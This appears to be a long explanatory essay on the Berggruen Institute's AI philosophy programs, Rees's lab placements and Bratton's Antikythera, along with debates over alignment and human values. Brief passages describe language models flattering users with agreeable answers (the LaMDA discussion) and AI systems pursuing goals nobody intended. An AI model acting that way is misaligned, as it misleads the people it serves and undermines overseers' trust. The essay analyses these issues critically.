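# The Berggruen Institute's AI philosophy programs: Transformations of the Human and Antikythera

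## Philosophers in AI laboratories: Transformations of the Human

The Berggruen Institute is a think tank in Los Angeles that works on governance, economics, geopolitics and technology. The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded it in 2010, and it also has centers in Beijing and Venice. In 2022 it had a staff of 30 and spent about $19 million, and in 2024 it had an endowment of $1 billion. It awards an annual $1 million prize for philosophy and culture. Gardels edits its magazine of ideas, *Noema*, which began in 2014 as *The WorldPost*. Since 2018 the Institute has run two programs on what artificial intelligence means for how people understand themselves. Transformations of the Human put philosophers and artists into AI laboratories. Antikythera, which the theorist Benjamin Bratton has directed since 2022, treats computation as a planetary system.

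Both programs touch on AI safety, but neither belongs to the mainstream of that field. Safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals nobody wanted it to have. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims or values people intend. They train models toward that behavior, test them for dangerous abilities and deception, and build ways to monitor and stop them.

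Transformations of the Human grew out of the philosopher Tobias Rees's dissatisfaction with academia, which he described in Quartz's *Why tech companies need to hire philosophers*. He thought the most important new ideas about human beings were arising in engineering and biology, but colleagues in the humanities saw this as a threat, and most engineers he approached were too busy to care. In 2016 he decided to give up his endowed chair. A little more than a year later, Berggruen offered him a small experimental program, and in spring 2018 he began calling AI and biotechnology laboratories to suggest that they hire philosophers and artists.

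He first organized two large workshops for famous AI engineers and famous philosophers. In Flaunt's *The Past is Always Tense, the Future Perfect*, he called the result "a colossal failure", with no conversation at all. So he turned to placements, in which a fellow would spend time with a research group every day, watch for moments when an engineering problem was also a philosophical one, and bring them to the others for discussion.

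The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Transformations of the Human* records a grant of $226,667 from February 2019 to February 2022 for a fellowship called "AI and the Human". The Berggruen Institute also announced that the program had joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. At the same time, the anthropologist Francis McKay went to AI4ALL, a nonprofit that works to widen access to AI, for a three-year study of AI's effects on identity and on underrepresented groups. According to Rees in Quartz, the program had teams at Element AI, Facebook and Google and in laboratories at MIT, Berkeley and Stanford.

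### Why a laboratory would need a philosopher

Rees begins in the 1630s, when reports of unfamiliar peoples were reaching Europe and philosophers wondered what all humans had in common. Their answer was intelligence, which they thought made humans more than nature and other than machines. Both distinctions were useful at the time. If everyone can reason, the clergy has no special authority over truth, and if nature has no mind, people can study it as mechanism. Rees argues that words such as "culture", "society" and "history" took on their modern sense within this framework and still presuppose it.

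Some things blur the line between human and nonhuman. Nobody can say exactly where a person ends and the microbes in the gut begin, and a neural network is a machine that learns. Rees concludes that engineers who build neural networks change what "learning" or "intelligence" can mean, usually without noticing, and that AI companies are therefore doing philosophy by accident. He argues that they should do it deliberately and involve philosophers while the design can still change.

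That last step needs more support than the others. Even if AI laboratories do upset our concepts, a philosopher could study the change from a university office, and having one in the laboratory might not improve its products. Rees answers that new concepts come out of the experiments themselves, so anyone who wants to shape those concepts has to help build the technology. His placements were a chance to test this claim about how laboratories work.

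Rees (2022) made the argument most fully in *Non-Human Words*, an essay about GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. The essay sorts Western ideas of language into three epochs. For Plato, Aristotle and their medieval successors, words gave access to the eternal order of things. For Hobbes and Descartes, words were a human tool for naming and ordering a mindless nature. From about 1900, with the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, language became the means by which humans invent meaning in a world that has none.

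In Rees's view, GPT-3 belongs to none of these. He compares it to structuralism, the school descended from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who described language as a system of relations that exists before any particular speaker. GPT-3 turns words into numbers, analyzes huge amounts of text, and calculates which word is likely to come next. On this view, the system produces language, and it hardly matters who or what is speaking. Human speech is then one form of language among others, alongside the clicks of sperm whales and the signals that pass between trees and fungi.

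Rees's main opponent in the essay is the linguist Emily Bender, who defines meaning as a relation between the forms of language and something outside language. A model trained only on the forms therefore cannot learn meaning, she argues, however fluent it sounds. Rees replies that this view of language is little more than a century old and rests on a division between humans and everything else, which GPT-3 has made untenable.

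The essay is imprecise about history. It puts Peter Abelard, who died in 1142, in the early fourteenth century, and it dates Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* to 1630 instead of 1637. These errors have little effect on the broad story. The reply to Bender has a more serious problem, because the age of an idea has no bearing on whether it is true. Her claim is about what a learner can extract from text alone, so it should be judged by evidence about learners. The definition Rees quotes also doesn't reserve meaning for humans, since a parrot, or a robot with a camera, could connect words to things outside language.

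### A philosopher in Yann LeCun's group

The program's best-documented fellow came down closer to Bender than to Rees. Jacob Browning had finished a doctorate at the New School in 2018 on theories of perception from Kant onward. The Berggruen Institute placed him with Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then also chief scientist at Facebook AI Research, and he worked at MIT as well. (The dates differ a little: Browning's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives the fellowship as 2019–21, while the Berggruen Institute's *Jacob Browning* has 2018–20.)

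He asked what it would mean to program a computer that cares. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he was to watch engineers at the programming stage and record how they discussed caring, even if they later rejected the idea as technically unfeasible. He had already co-edited *Giving a Damn*, a book of essays on John Haugeland, the philosopher who held that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn.

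The first results had much in common with Rees's views. In a December 2020 essay for *Noema*, Browning defended what he called mindless learning and argued that AI need not copy people at all. If learning means getting better at a task over time, it requires only many trials, some way of varying them, and a signal that distinguishes better from worse. Evolution works this way, and so did AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that went through 30 million trials before making a famous move no expert expected. Browning wrote that GPT-3 has adapted to the world of text and not to the world we live in, and that people who mock it for failing to be human miss how well it fits its own niche.

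Two years later, Browning's emphasis had moved to what such systems lack. In *AI and the limits of language*, he and LeCun argue that language is a narrow and heavily compressed way of storing knowledge. A musical score, for example, leaves out most of what a recording contains, and a recording leaves out the skill of playing. People understand one another's sentences because they already share a nonlinguistic grasp of the world, which they got by looking, handling things and imitating others. A model that learns from text lacks that grasp. Browning and LeCun say it has "understanding", but a shallow kind, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence.

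Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that such a system could explain long division without being able to do it, and that its memory reached back about a paragraph. Models in 2026 can do long division and process whole books at once. The central claim is harder to judge, because leading models now also learn from images and sound, so "language alone" no longer describes them. LeCun has not changed his position. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told a full hall in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

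The collaboration also produced technical philosophy. *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Browning and LeCun, 2023) discusses a 2011 test in which a machine must resolve ambiguous sentences. The test's designers had believed that only a system that really thinks could pass. The original question about caring appeared in print at least in the title of a 2023 *Noema* piece with LeCun, "AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms". Browning's list of publications is long and respectable, but it doesn't seem to include the study described in the grant, of how engineers at MIT and NYU talked about caring while they worked.

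Browning probably helped LeCun argue for a direction he had already chosen, rather than changing what he built. LeCun now leads a company, AMI Labs, that develops "world models", systems that learn from sensory data how the physical world behaves. That is close to what his essay with Browning recommended. But The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026) describes the company as the culmination of 15 years of his work, which puts the start around 2011, well before Browning arrived.

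The other placements are even less well documented. The Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human (ToftH)*, a progress report from the first year of the pandemic, mentions two researchers who worked alongside engineers on the everyday robot project at X, Google's laboratory for long-shot ideas. They asked whether a machine's learning could be bodily instead of abstract. The report doesn't identify any feature of the robot that changed as a result. It gives much more detail about art. Five of the program's artist fellows showed work in *Uncanny Valley*, an exhibition at the de Young Museum in San Francisco that originated in the program's AI working group, and Browning helped make a timeline of AI for the catalogue.

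There is no public evidence that the program changed any AI model, training method or product. Some influence is possible, since companies seldom publish such details and a useful remark in a meeting leaves no record. Still, the program's stated aim was to feed its findings back into AI development, and nearly everything known about the program comes from Rees, his fellows, the Institute and its funder, all of whom had reason to mention such a success.

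### Rees after the Institute

In 2021 Rees turned from placements to teaching. The Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human (ToftH) Launches a Pilot Project* offered up to 12 places on a seven-month course in the San Francisco Bay Area, ending with an internship at "client sites like Google and Facebook". The word "client" fits poorly with his earlier assurance that the work did not serve corporate ends. By the time the first students arrived on December 1, 2021, each with $40,000, the program had left the Institute, or "graduated", as the Institute put it, into an independent nonprofit. Rees was its chief executive, and it had support from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of the Institute's board. The outside faculty and guest lecturers listed included LeCun and Bratton. GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, calls the school "short lived" in its biography *Tobias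 Rees*.

The Institute continued to study the subject under another name, Future Humans, a theme with the scholar Claire Isabel Webb as associate director. The Institute describes the theme as a study of what it means to be and remain human while AI, synthetic biology and space exploration unsettle the categories of life and mind.

Rees later founded Limn, a studio for philosophy, art and technology, and became a visiting fellow at Google. Since then he has mainly argued that AI is neither a human mind nor a tool. In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a February 2025 interview in *Noema*, he explains this by comparing two generations of AI. From the 1950s to the early 2000s, engineers wrote rules, and a program was a tool that could do only what the rules covered. A deep-learning system finds patterns in its data on its own and can then answer questions that weren't in that data. Rees sees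 this as a kind of agency, even though the system isn't alive and has no inner life as we know it. People used to assume that only living things with an inner life could have agency.

Browning's essay on mindless learning suggests a more modest reading. Evolution also produces solutions that nobody specified, and few people would call evolution an agent. Behavior that the builders did not program shows that the old picture of a machine is too simple, but it takes a further argument to show that the machine is an agent, and the interview doesn't include one.

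The blogger Doug Belshaw objected more rudely in *Philosophically discontinuous times?*, calling the interview "bollocks" and advising readers to follow the money. He pointed to Rees's post at Google and former role as an editor at *Noema*. Having an interest does not make Rees wrong, but it is relevant because he ends the interview by calling for investment in "philosophical R&D labs" and runs a very similar organization himself.

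He continued the campaign at Freiburg in 2025, where he called AI a philosophical earthquake for Europe, according to the University of Freiburg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *AI, Bauhaus and the Case for Philosophical R&D* (Hankins, 2026) reports his view that the true danger lies less in the speed of the technology than in how slowly human concepts catch up.

Rees disagrees with the AI safety field on this point. In August 2023, he described an exchange with someone from the European Commission at a 2019 meeting at Bellagio, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference center in Italy. She said that nobody should build technical systems that humans cannot fully understand and control. When he answered that it was not so easy, she replied, "Then don't build them." He was a little shocked, and put her reply down to a fear of the new.

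She worried about what a system might do. Safety researchers ask the same question about a particular model: whether it will cause harm, under what conditions, and whether anyone could stop it. If a test goes badly, a company can delay the release. Rees wants to know which of our categories the model breaks and what people might think once they let those categories go. A system can be dangerous without breaking any of them, as when an autopilot that fits every old idea of a machine kills its passengers. A program that upsets all our ideas about language may do little harm.

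They do meet at one point. In the same reflection, Rees locates the value of AI in an agency that neither its builders nor its users can account for. People working on alignment see a gap between what the builders intended and what the system does as the problem. Rees wants builders and regulators to work closely together, but he offers no way to find out before release whether that agency is dangerous and, unlike the woman from the Commission, no rule for what to do when nobody can tell.

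## Antikythera's theory of planetary computation

The Berggruen Institute launched Antikythera in autumn 2022 in partnership with One Project, a nonprofit foundation. Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, set it up as a studio, whereas Rees had placed philosophers in outside laboratories. Bratton had already run two similar programs at the Strelka Institute in Moscow, which stopped operating after Russia invaded Ukraine.

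He starts from a similar position to Rees. In the launch interview, *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, he told *Noema* that reality has changed faster than the concepts available to describe it, and that philosophers should make new ones by working with technology directly instead of asking what Hegel would think about Google. His subject is much larger than Rees's, though. He uses "planetary computation" to mean the Earth-wide system of sensors, satellites, cables, data centers and software, which he regards as something the planet has grown through humans.

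The program is named after a device found in 1901 in a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. The device dates from about 200 BC and calculated the movements of the stars and planets. Bratton thinks it shows that computation began as a way for people to orient themselves in the cosmos, and he contrasts this view with that of philosophers, including Derrida, who dismiss "mere calculation". The device is better as a symbol of this idea than as historical evidence for it. In a lecture at MIT published by Antikythera, Bratton says it is only "apocryphally" the first computer, and he also traces computation to Sumerian clay tablets, which were mostly receipts.

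The first studio ran from February to June 2023. Antikythera's *Call for researchers* (2022) offered 15 to 18 places, with housing and $4,000 a month. Twelve researchers took part, working in the Bradbury Building in Los Angeles. According to TransArtists' *Berggruen Institute*, the plan combined design briefs, theory seminars and technical workshops. Bratton took the format from architecture schools, where students can explore ideas without a commission. He thinks people designing software need the same freedom because software has taken over much of architecture's role in organizing people in space and time. He wanted projects whose designers couldn't tell whether success would be the best thing in the world or the worst.

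One group proposed the Whole Earth Codec, a speculative design for a very large AI model that would learn from many kinds of ecological data. Antikythera's *2024 Research Studio, CSM, London* describes the Codec's purpose as letting the planet observe itself. Another group worked on "planetary counter-simulation", in which rival states simulate themselves and each other before they negotiate. Each state therefore has a reason to corrupt the data behind the other's simulation, a problem that military planners could recognize today.

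### The Stack

The theory behind the studio comes from Bratton's 2016 book *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*. Engineers call a set of technical layers a "stack". A user's command travels down through the layers and the result travels back up (Public Seminar, 2016). Bratton applies this model to the whole planet and distinguishes six layers: earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user.

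When someone orders a driverless taxi, she is the user and the app on her phone is the interface. The system has to locate both her and the car, so each needs an address. The car drives through the city, a company's servers in the cloud arrange the ride, and the electricity and minerals the ride requires come from the earth layer. Nobody planned the whole arrangement, which is why Bratton calls it an "accidental megastructure". Engineers can replace what occupies one layer without rebuilding the rest. For Bratton, anything that can send purposeful signals through the layers counts as a user, including an algorithm, a robot, a tree with a sensor on it, or the taxi itself.

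The political part of the theory is that cloud platforms now do jobs people used to expect from states, such as verifying identity, making maps and issuing currency, and that rules are moving from legal institutions into equipment. Bratton's example is the airport gate, where an official appears to be judging the traveler, but the system is really checking her data record and opens the door if the record passes. The example shows how much authority a database can have, but it is weaker evidence that platforms are displacing governments, since a government still decides who may cross the border.

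### Computation as a way of knowing

Bratton's central argument is that computation is both a tool and a way to learn about the world. He thinks people have mostly wasted the second use. He adapts a distinction from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem between instrumental technologies, such as bulldozers, which matter mainly for what they do, and epistemological technologies, such as telescopes, which matter most for what they reveal about the world. Bratton often calls the second kind "existential", which is Lem's own word.

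In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation* (2025), a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Bratton describes how such a technology affects its makers. People build an instrument based on their current picture of the world, and when they use it properly, they find that the picture was wrong. Sometimes the discovery also removes them from a privileged place in that picture. He calls this a Copernican trauma, a phrase he credits to Freud, and considers such moments extremely valuable.

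Bratton's main example is climate change. Nobody can see the average state of the atmosphere shift over a century. Scientists gather readings from satellites, ocean sensors and ice cores, and run supercomputer simulations of past, present and future climate. Bratton argues that climate change became an established fact only through this work. That fact then led to the idea of the Anthropocene, a geological age shaped by humans, and to a politics in which people mobilize against a future they know from a simulation.

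Bratton's "only" is too strong. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees, and in 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar used weather-station records to argue that warming had begun. Computers made possible an experiment that nobody could perform on the Earth itself. Researchers simulate the climate with and without human emissions and compare both results with the measurements, which is one of the main ways they separate human influence from natural variation. Bratton's claim therefore holds in the weaker sense that simulation turned a well-founded suspicion into a detailed account that people could test.

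Bratton is less convincing about who does the knowing. Astronomers linked telescopes across the globe to make an image of a black hole, and he told his MIT audience that "the planet itself took the picture". This is harmless as a reminder that astronomers are part of nature, but taken literally it leaves out the people who chose the target, wrote the software and checked the result. Describing events this way can also leave out the people responsible for a failure.

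### The five themes

Antikythera's five original research themes included synthetic intelligence, which dealt with the long-term implications of machine intelligence, and hemispherical stacks, which dealt with the geopolitics of computation. Recursive simulations covered models that change the world they represent, as climate forecasts do when governments act on them. The economic theme was synthetic catallaxy, from Friedrich Hayek's word for the order that arises from market exchange. It included the effects of automation, prices that account for environmental damage, and the return of economic planning.

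The fifth theme is planetary sapience, meaning human and artificial intelligence that can understand and sustain the planetary conditions it depends on. Bratton begins with the paradox that human intelligence worked out the age of the Earth, human evolution and the human effect on the climate at about the time it made that effect dangerous. He asks what kinds of intelligence could escape this predicament, and expects machines to be among them. For him, the happiest news possible is that evolution might not peak with "one terraforming species of nomadic primates".

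The theory offers much more on understanding than on sustaining. Global emissions kept rising for decades after climate scientists had explained the danger, so a lack of knowledge can't have been the only obstacle. Money was another, but the later list of themes in the Berggruen Institute's *Antikythera* replaces synthetic catallaxy, the theme that dealt with money, with planetary computation. The program doesn't seem to have explained the change. Its first studio did produce one project on synthetic catallaxy, a history of price as a way of processing information.

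### The Model Is the Message

Bratton uses "synthetic intelligence" for artificially composed intelligence, whether or not it resembles human thought. The fullest account of the idea is *The Model Is The Message*, a 2022 essay he wrote with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Google had just put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he published his conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA and claimed that it was a sentient person. Agüera y Arcas was not a neutral commentator, because he had helped evaluate that claim for Google.

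Bratton and Agüera y Arcas think Lemoine projected a person onto LaMDA, but that its behavior still needed explaining. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot that people confided in, gave scripted replies, whereas LaMDA composed new sentences to suit Lemoine. "It is no one but whomever it thinks you want it to be," they write. They infer that LaMDA was "mind modeling", or representing what Lemoine expected and how it appeared to him. Social animals do this too, and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano suggests that consciousness arose when minds began to model themselves. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas conclude that LaMDA may have had some real intelligence, though not the kind Lemoine claimed.

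The transcripts are weak evidence for that. Leading questions often get agreeable answers in ordinary conversation, so a system could learn the pattern from its training text without representing Lemoine. To tell whether it represents the user, researchers would have to look inside the model, or change what a user believes while keeping the questions much the same. Models do give agreeable answers to leading questions, a behavior AI researchers now call sycophancy and try to train out.

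The authors also dispute the term "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They reply briefly that real parrots have extraordinary minds, which is true but irrelevant to Bender's argument. Antikythera's *Synthetic Intelligence* replies differently, "Yes, you are a stochastic parrot." But even if people also talk by prediction, they don't learn from text alone, and Bender's argument is about machines that do.

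The essay makes a better argument with a sentence about a bowling ball that can't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Grammar alone doesn't settle what "it" refers to, so the reader has to know something about balls and suitcases. Older programs failed at this, but large models trained only on text did surprisingly well, because people put so much information about the world into their sentences. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas compare such a model to someone on the shore watching a man drown. The watcher doesn't know water as the drowning man does, but it would be odd to say that he knows nothing about water. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), Agüera y Arcas goes further, arguing that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense".

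The bowling-ball case counts against the strongest version of Bender's view, that a machine can learn nothing about meaning from text alone. It is compatible with Browning and LeCun's view that the understanding a machine gets from text is real but shallow. It has no bearing on Lemoine's claim, since a system could get the suitcase right whether or not it felt anything.

The rest of the essay is mostly about what happens when language models are everywhere. The authors identify seven problems:

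- Machines that speak human languages may outnumber people, perhaps by 100,000 to one, and the languages may then evolve partly without us.
- Models may learn from text that other models wrote, and grow narrower or more biased.
- People may see intentions in a machine that aren't there.
- Scientists may be unable to tell whether a pattern found by AI is an insight or noise.
- A ban on machines that pass for human may be hard to apply as people and AI systems become more entangled.
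- The training data covers only a small part of human language.
- Training large models takes a lot of energy.

This was a good list for mid-2022. Researchers have since reproduced the second problem in experiments, calling it "model collapse", and Antikythera built its 2026 Agentworld scenario around the first. The paper underestimated the energy problem. It said that sharing video memes used far more energy than AI did, and that the world might need only a few general models, each with a little further training. *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, adapted from the tenth-anniversary edition of *The Stack*, describes platforms trying to secure as much electricity as they can, on a scale that might revive nuclear power.

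Critics of large models had proposed smaller ones with carefully chosen data. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas object that somebody would then have to decide which language was correct, and they would rather "include it all". They have a point, but, as their own complaint about narrow data implies, companies that scrape the web also make choices.

Bratton had been arguing against human-centered ideas of AI for years. In an early version of the argument, the February 2015 *New York Times* essay "Outing A.I.", he wrote that people who expect AI to resemble them will overlook the AI already used in trading, vehicles and recommendation engines. He added that they may fear a machine that finds them irrelevant even more than one that wants to kill them. He later used the argument against alignment itself in the lecture "After Alignment".

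Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, replied in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, published in the online edition of the journal *boundary 2*. He argues that machine indifference is as much folklore as machine malice. A bulldozer with an unconscious driver is dangerous, but calling the bulldozer intelligent doesn't help anyone understand the danger. He worries more that this language lets people escape blame. Attributing the 2008 financial crash to inscrutable algorithms excuses the bankers, he argues, and calling a weapon autonomous excuses those who built and deployed it.

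The bulldozer comparison doesn't fit current AI agents well, because their behavior is easier to predict by asking what goal they are pursuing and what information they have. But Carrico's point about blame doesn't depend on the comparison, since a dog has a mind of its own and its owner is still responsible when it bites someone. Bratton comes closest to replying in the 2022 essay, where he and Agüera y Arcas quote an unnamed critic who won't discuss sentient robots because humans are harming humans. They answer that they want to discuss the robots for that same reason, and because machines are changing how people think about thinking. That is a fair defense of the subject, but it doesn't establish who is responsible when a machine causes harm.

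### Hemispherical stacks

Bratton's later work on hemispherical stacks corrects the impression *The Stack* can give that platforms are replacing governments. Hemispherical stacks are rival, partly closed systems of chips, clouds, networks and software, each tied to a geopolitical bloc. Bratton, Chen and Likavčan count an American, a Chinese, an Indian and a Gulf stack, and perhaps a European one. They deny that states are withering away, arguing that states have always gathered information about their societies and are now becoming cloud platforms themselves. They also make the much stronger claim that the division of world politics among several powers and the division of computation are "the same phenomenon".

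Bratton was writing about this by 2018, and much of what has happened since supports him. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

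Bratton's layers help describe the draft, which would restrict where a Chinese model runs, at the cloud layer, but leave the interface open to foreigners. A stack can therefore be closed at one layer and open at another, so "partly closed" is the right description. But the draft fits less well with his view that governance is moving into technical systems at the expense of legal institutions, because a ministry wrote the list that engineers will have to obey. The ministry also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Governments restricted exports of strategic goods long before the cloud existed, so an ordinary theory of great-power rivalry would have predicted much the same thing.

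The talks between the United States and China are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

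None of this amounts to much yet, but the two governments were discussing shared limits within weeks of China's move to tighten control over its technology. Politics and computation could not move in different directions like this if they were a single phenomenon. It is safer to say that they are closely linked and that governments still have some choice about how far the division goes.

### A design brief for whom?

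Bratton calls *The Stack* a "design brief", and the sociologist R. Joshua Scannell asks who it is for. *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, his review for *boundary 2*, calls the book "often brilliant and regularly exasperating". Scannell accepts that digital systems have combined into something that governs people, but complains that Bratton stops at the point where somebody would have to choose. For example, Bratton writes that geoengineering is in a way inevitable, and that we may have to settle how it is done and by whom before anyone can properly frame the question. Scannell thinks that sounds like planetary dictatorship, and asks whether Google or Mark Zuckerberg would be in charge.

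Scannell also finds democracy missing from the book. It opens with a speech in which Hillary Clinton compares the future of world governance to a Frank Gehry building, complicated but highly intentional. Scannell takes this to mean government by experts, in which the public can't see how the system works and must trust that the experts mean well. His example is the police body camera. The state authorizes an officer to use force, but Axon, formerly Taser, controls the servers that the camera relies on. Bratton's theory describes this arrangement well, but Scannell wants it to describe the people being filmed too.

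Scannell also can't tell whether the layers are real things or just useful concepts, but Bratton has an answer. In an earlier essay, *The Black Stack*, published in e-flux, he described the Stack as both a machine and a schema of machines. In the anniversary edition, he calls the theory a "heuristic framework", more an aid to spotting patterns than a map. Readers can therefore judge it by whether it helps them make sense of events, and it does help with the Chinese export rules.

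He has less to offer on the question of who chooses. In the launch interview, he complains that people built planetary computation as fast as possible, paid for it with advertising, and turned it into "a giant slot machine". He wants to redefine its purpose, but he proposes no institution that could decide what that purpose should be, and no way for people who dislike the result to reverse it.

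## The case against aligning AI with human values

In a June 2023 lecture called "After Alignment", Bratton developed his distrust of human-centered AI into an argument about alignment. That March, thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, had signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bratton ridiculed asking "Those In Charge" to press a pause button that didn't exist, but he thought "who is in charge?" was the right question.

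In the transcript, which Antikythera published, Bratton starts from an apparent contradiction. Critics concerned with AI ethics object that AI reflects society, including its prejudices, while people who work on alignment object that AI is dangerously unlike us. Bratton admits that this is a "cartoon binary" and that he has the popular version of alignment in mind more than the serious research. Both objections can be true, since a system can pick up people's prejudices from its training data and still pursue a goal that nobody wanted.

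He accepts lower-case "alignment" as a tactic for making a machine do what someone intends, but he objects to "Alignment" with a capital A, the belief that human values should guide the development of machine intelligence over the long run. He thinks this belief depends on "Reflectionism", his name for the idea that AI does or should resemble people.

He distrusts human values as a target for AI because some are terrible, and a powerful model that served the worst ones would be terrible too. He also distrusts human self-image because people are often wrong about how their own minds work. An AI that imitates people's idea of thinking could keep them from learning what AI might teach them about how thinking works.

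Bratton would rather "orient" AI toward "viable planetary futures", with planetary sapience as the long-term aim. He also wants people to adjust to what AI discovers, as they adjusted to learning in 1924 that there were other galaxies. One of his studio's projects, the Whole Earth Codec, is about how an AI might align with an ecosystem instead of with "you or me".

But calling a planet "viable" is also a value judgment. A planet with one billion people and vast forests might be viable, and so might one with ten billion people and few forests. Choosing between them requires values, and the lecture doesn't explain whose values to use if human values are suspect.

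### What alignment means

The strength of the objection depends on how alignment is defined. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines it narrowly. He calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, it has made a mistake, but it is still aligned by this definition. Christiano treats the question of what is right as a separate problem. He also admits that neither "trying" nor "what H wants" is precise yet.

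This definition is close to Bratton's lower-case alignment. It doesn't require universal values or an AI that resembles its operator. An AI could be perfectly aligned with a criminal under it, which is one reason other writers want a broader definition.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can conflict. If a smoker who wants to quit tells an assistant to order cigarettes, his instruction and past purchases favor the order, but his interests and the preference he would have on reflection count against it. Gabriel would combine these elements under a set of principles.

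In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI should be aligned with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with human preferences. They argue that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

The most ambitious definition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" from 2004, which is included in *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb's Stanford course slides. Under this definition, an AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together, wherever those wishes converge. Bratton's criticism applies much better to this definition than to Christiano's.

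### The five stages

A year after the lecture, Bratton's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024) extended the argument to nearly everyone who worries about AI. It opens at an OpenAI retreat where the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, burned a wooden effigy of "unaligned" AI. Bratton regards the ceremony as a reaction to a Copernican trauma. Freud listed three such traumas: Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the center of the universe, Darwin's theory of evolution, and Freud's own psychoanalysis. Bratton adds AI, because it shows that intelligence is neither unique to humans nor what it feels like from the inside.

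Since trauma brings grief, he sorts Western reactions to AI by the five stages that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969:

- Denial is the view that AI isn't real or isn't intelligent. Bratton grants that skeptics helped to expose the limits of older, rule-based AI, but complains that many now change their standards whenever a system does something they had called impossible.
- Anger is the response of people who see AI as an attack on human dignity or freedom. His example is the crowd that set fire to a driverless car in San Francisco.
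- Bargaining includes regulation, AI ethics and alignment. People at this stage accept that AI is powerful and hope to control it through laws, advisory boards and shared values.
- Depression includes the fear that AI will cause human extinction.
- Acceptance is the view that machine intelligence comes out of a long evolutionary process that nobody controls.

Bratton is closest to acceptance, but he criticizes it as "in a rush to abdicate", because a person who thinks everything had to happen no longer feels responsible for any of it. He prefers what he calls "non-grief", the view that today's AI was not inevitable and will not last in its present form, and that people should use it to rethink what "life", "technology" and "intelligence" mean.

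He calls the scheme "mere typology" and not a psychological diagnosis, says that every stage contains some insight, and grants that AI carries real risks. He adds that none of the stages deals adequately with the most serious challenges, but he doesn't say what they are.

### Whose values?

Apart from the stages, the essay makes several arguments whose soundness doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. One is that alignment rests on a "leap of faith" that human values are self-evident, discoverable and universal.

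Many people who write about alignment deny this themselves. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi say that evidence and reason are unlikely to persuade everyone of a single moral theory. They conclude that people must agree on principles, since otherwise some would impose their views on the rest. Gabriel had already argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than true ones.

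This answers the charge of naivety, but agreement may be very hard to reach. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews formal models in which no single objective can satisfy everyone. The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduces the problem, because an AI tutor and an AI legal assistant could follow different standards. It would help less with one very powerful system that acted for everybody. Someone would also still have to decide who takes part in the negotiation.

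Bratton gets some support from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk of extinction seriously. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith pointed out that the usual argument for fearing an AI with slightly different values also applies to other people. If a superintelligent version of your mother rearranged the universe to suit her values, you might find the result worthless. He said he had heard no argument that people's values would converge if they reflected on them. He also worried that fixing the values of future minds could be a kind of tyranny.

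In response, Carlsmith proposes using norms such as tolerance, property rights and respect for boundaries, which people already rely on to live with others who want different things. If your neighbor spends his weekends in his own backyard on a hobby you find pointless, you leave him alone. These norms don't require agreement about what makes a good life, so developers could train an AI to respect them without first discovering universal values.

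### Rules for something nobody understands

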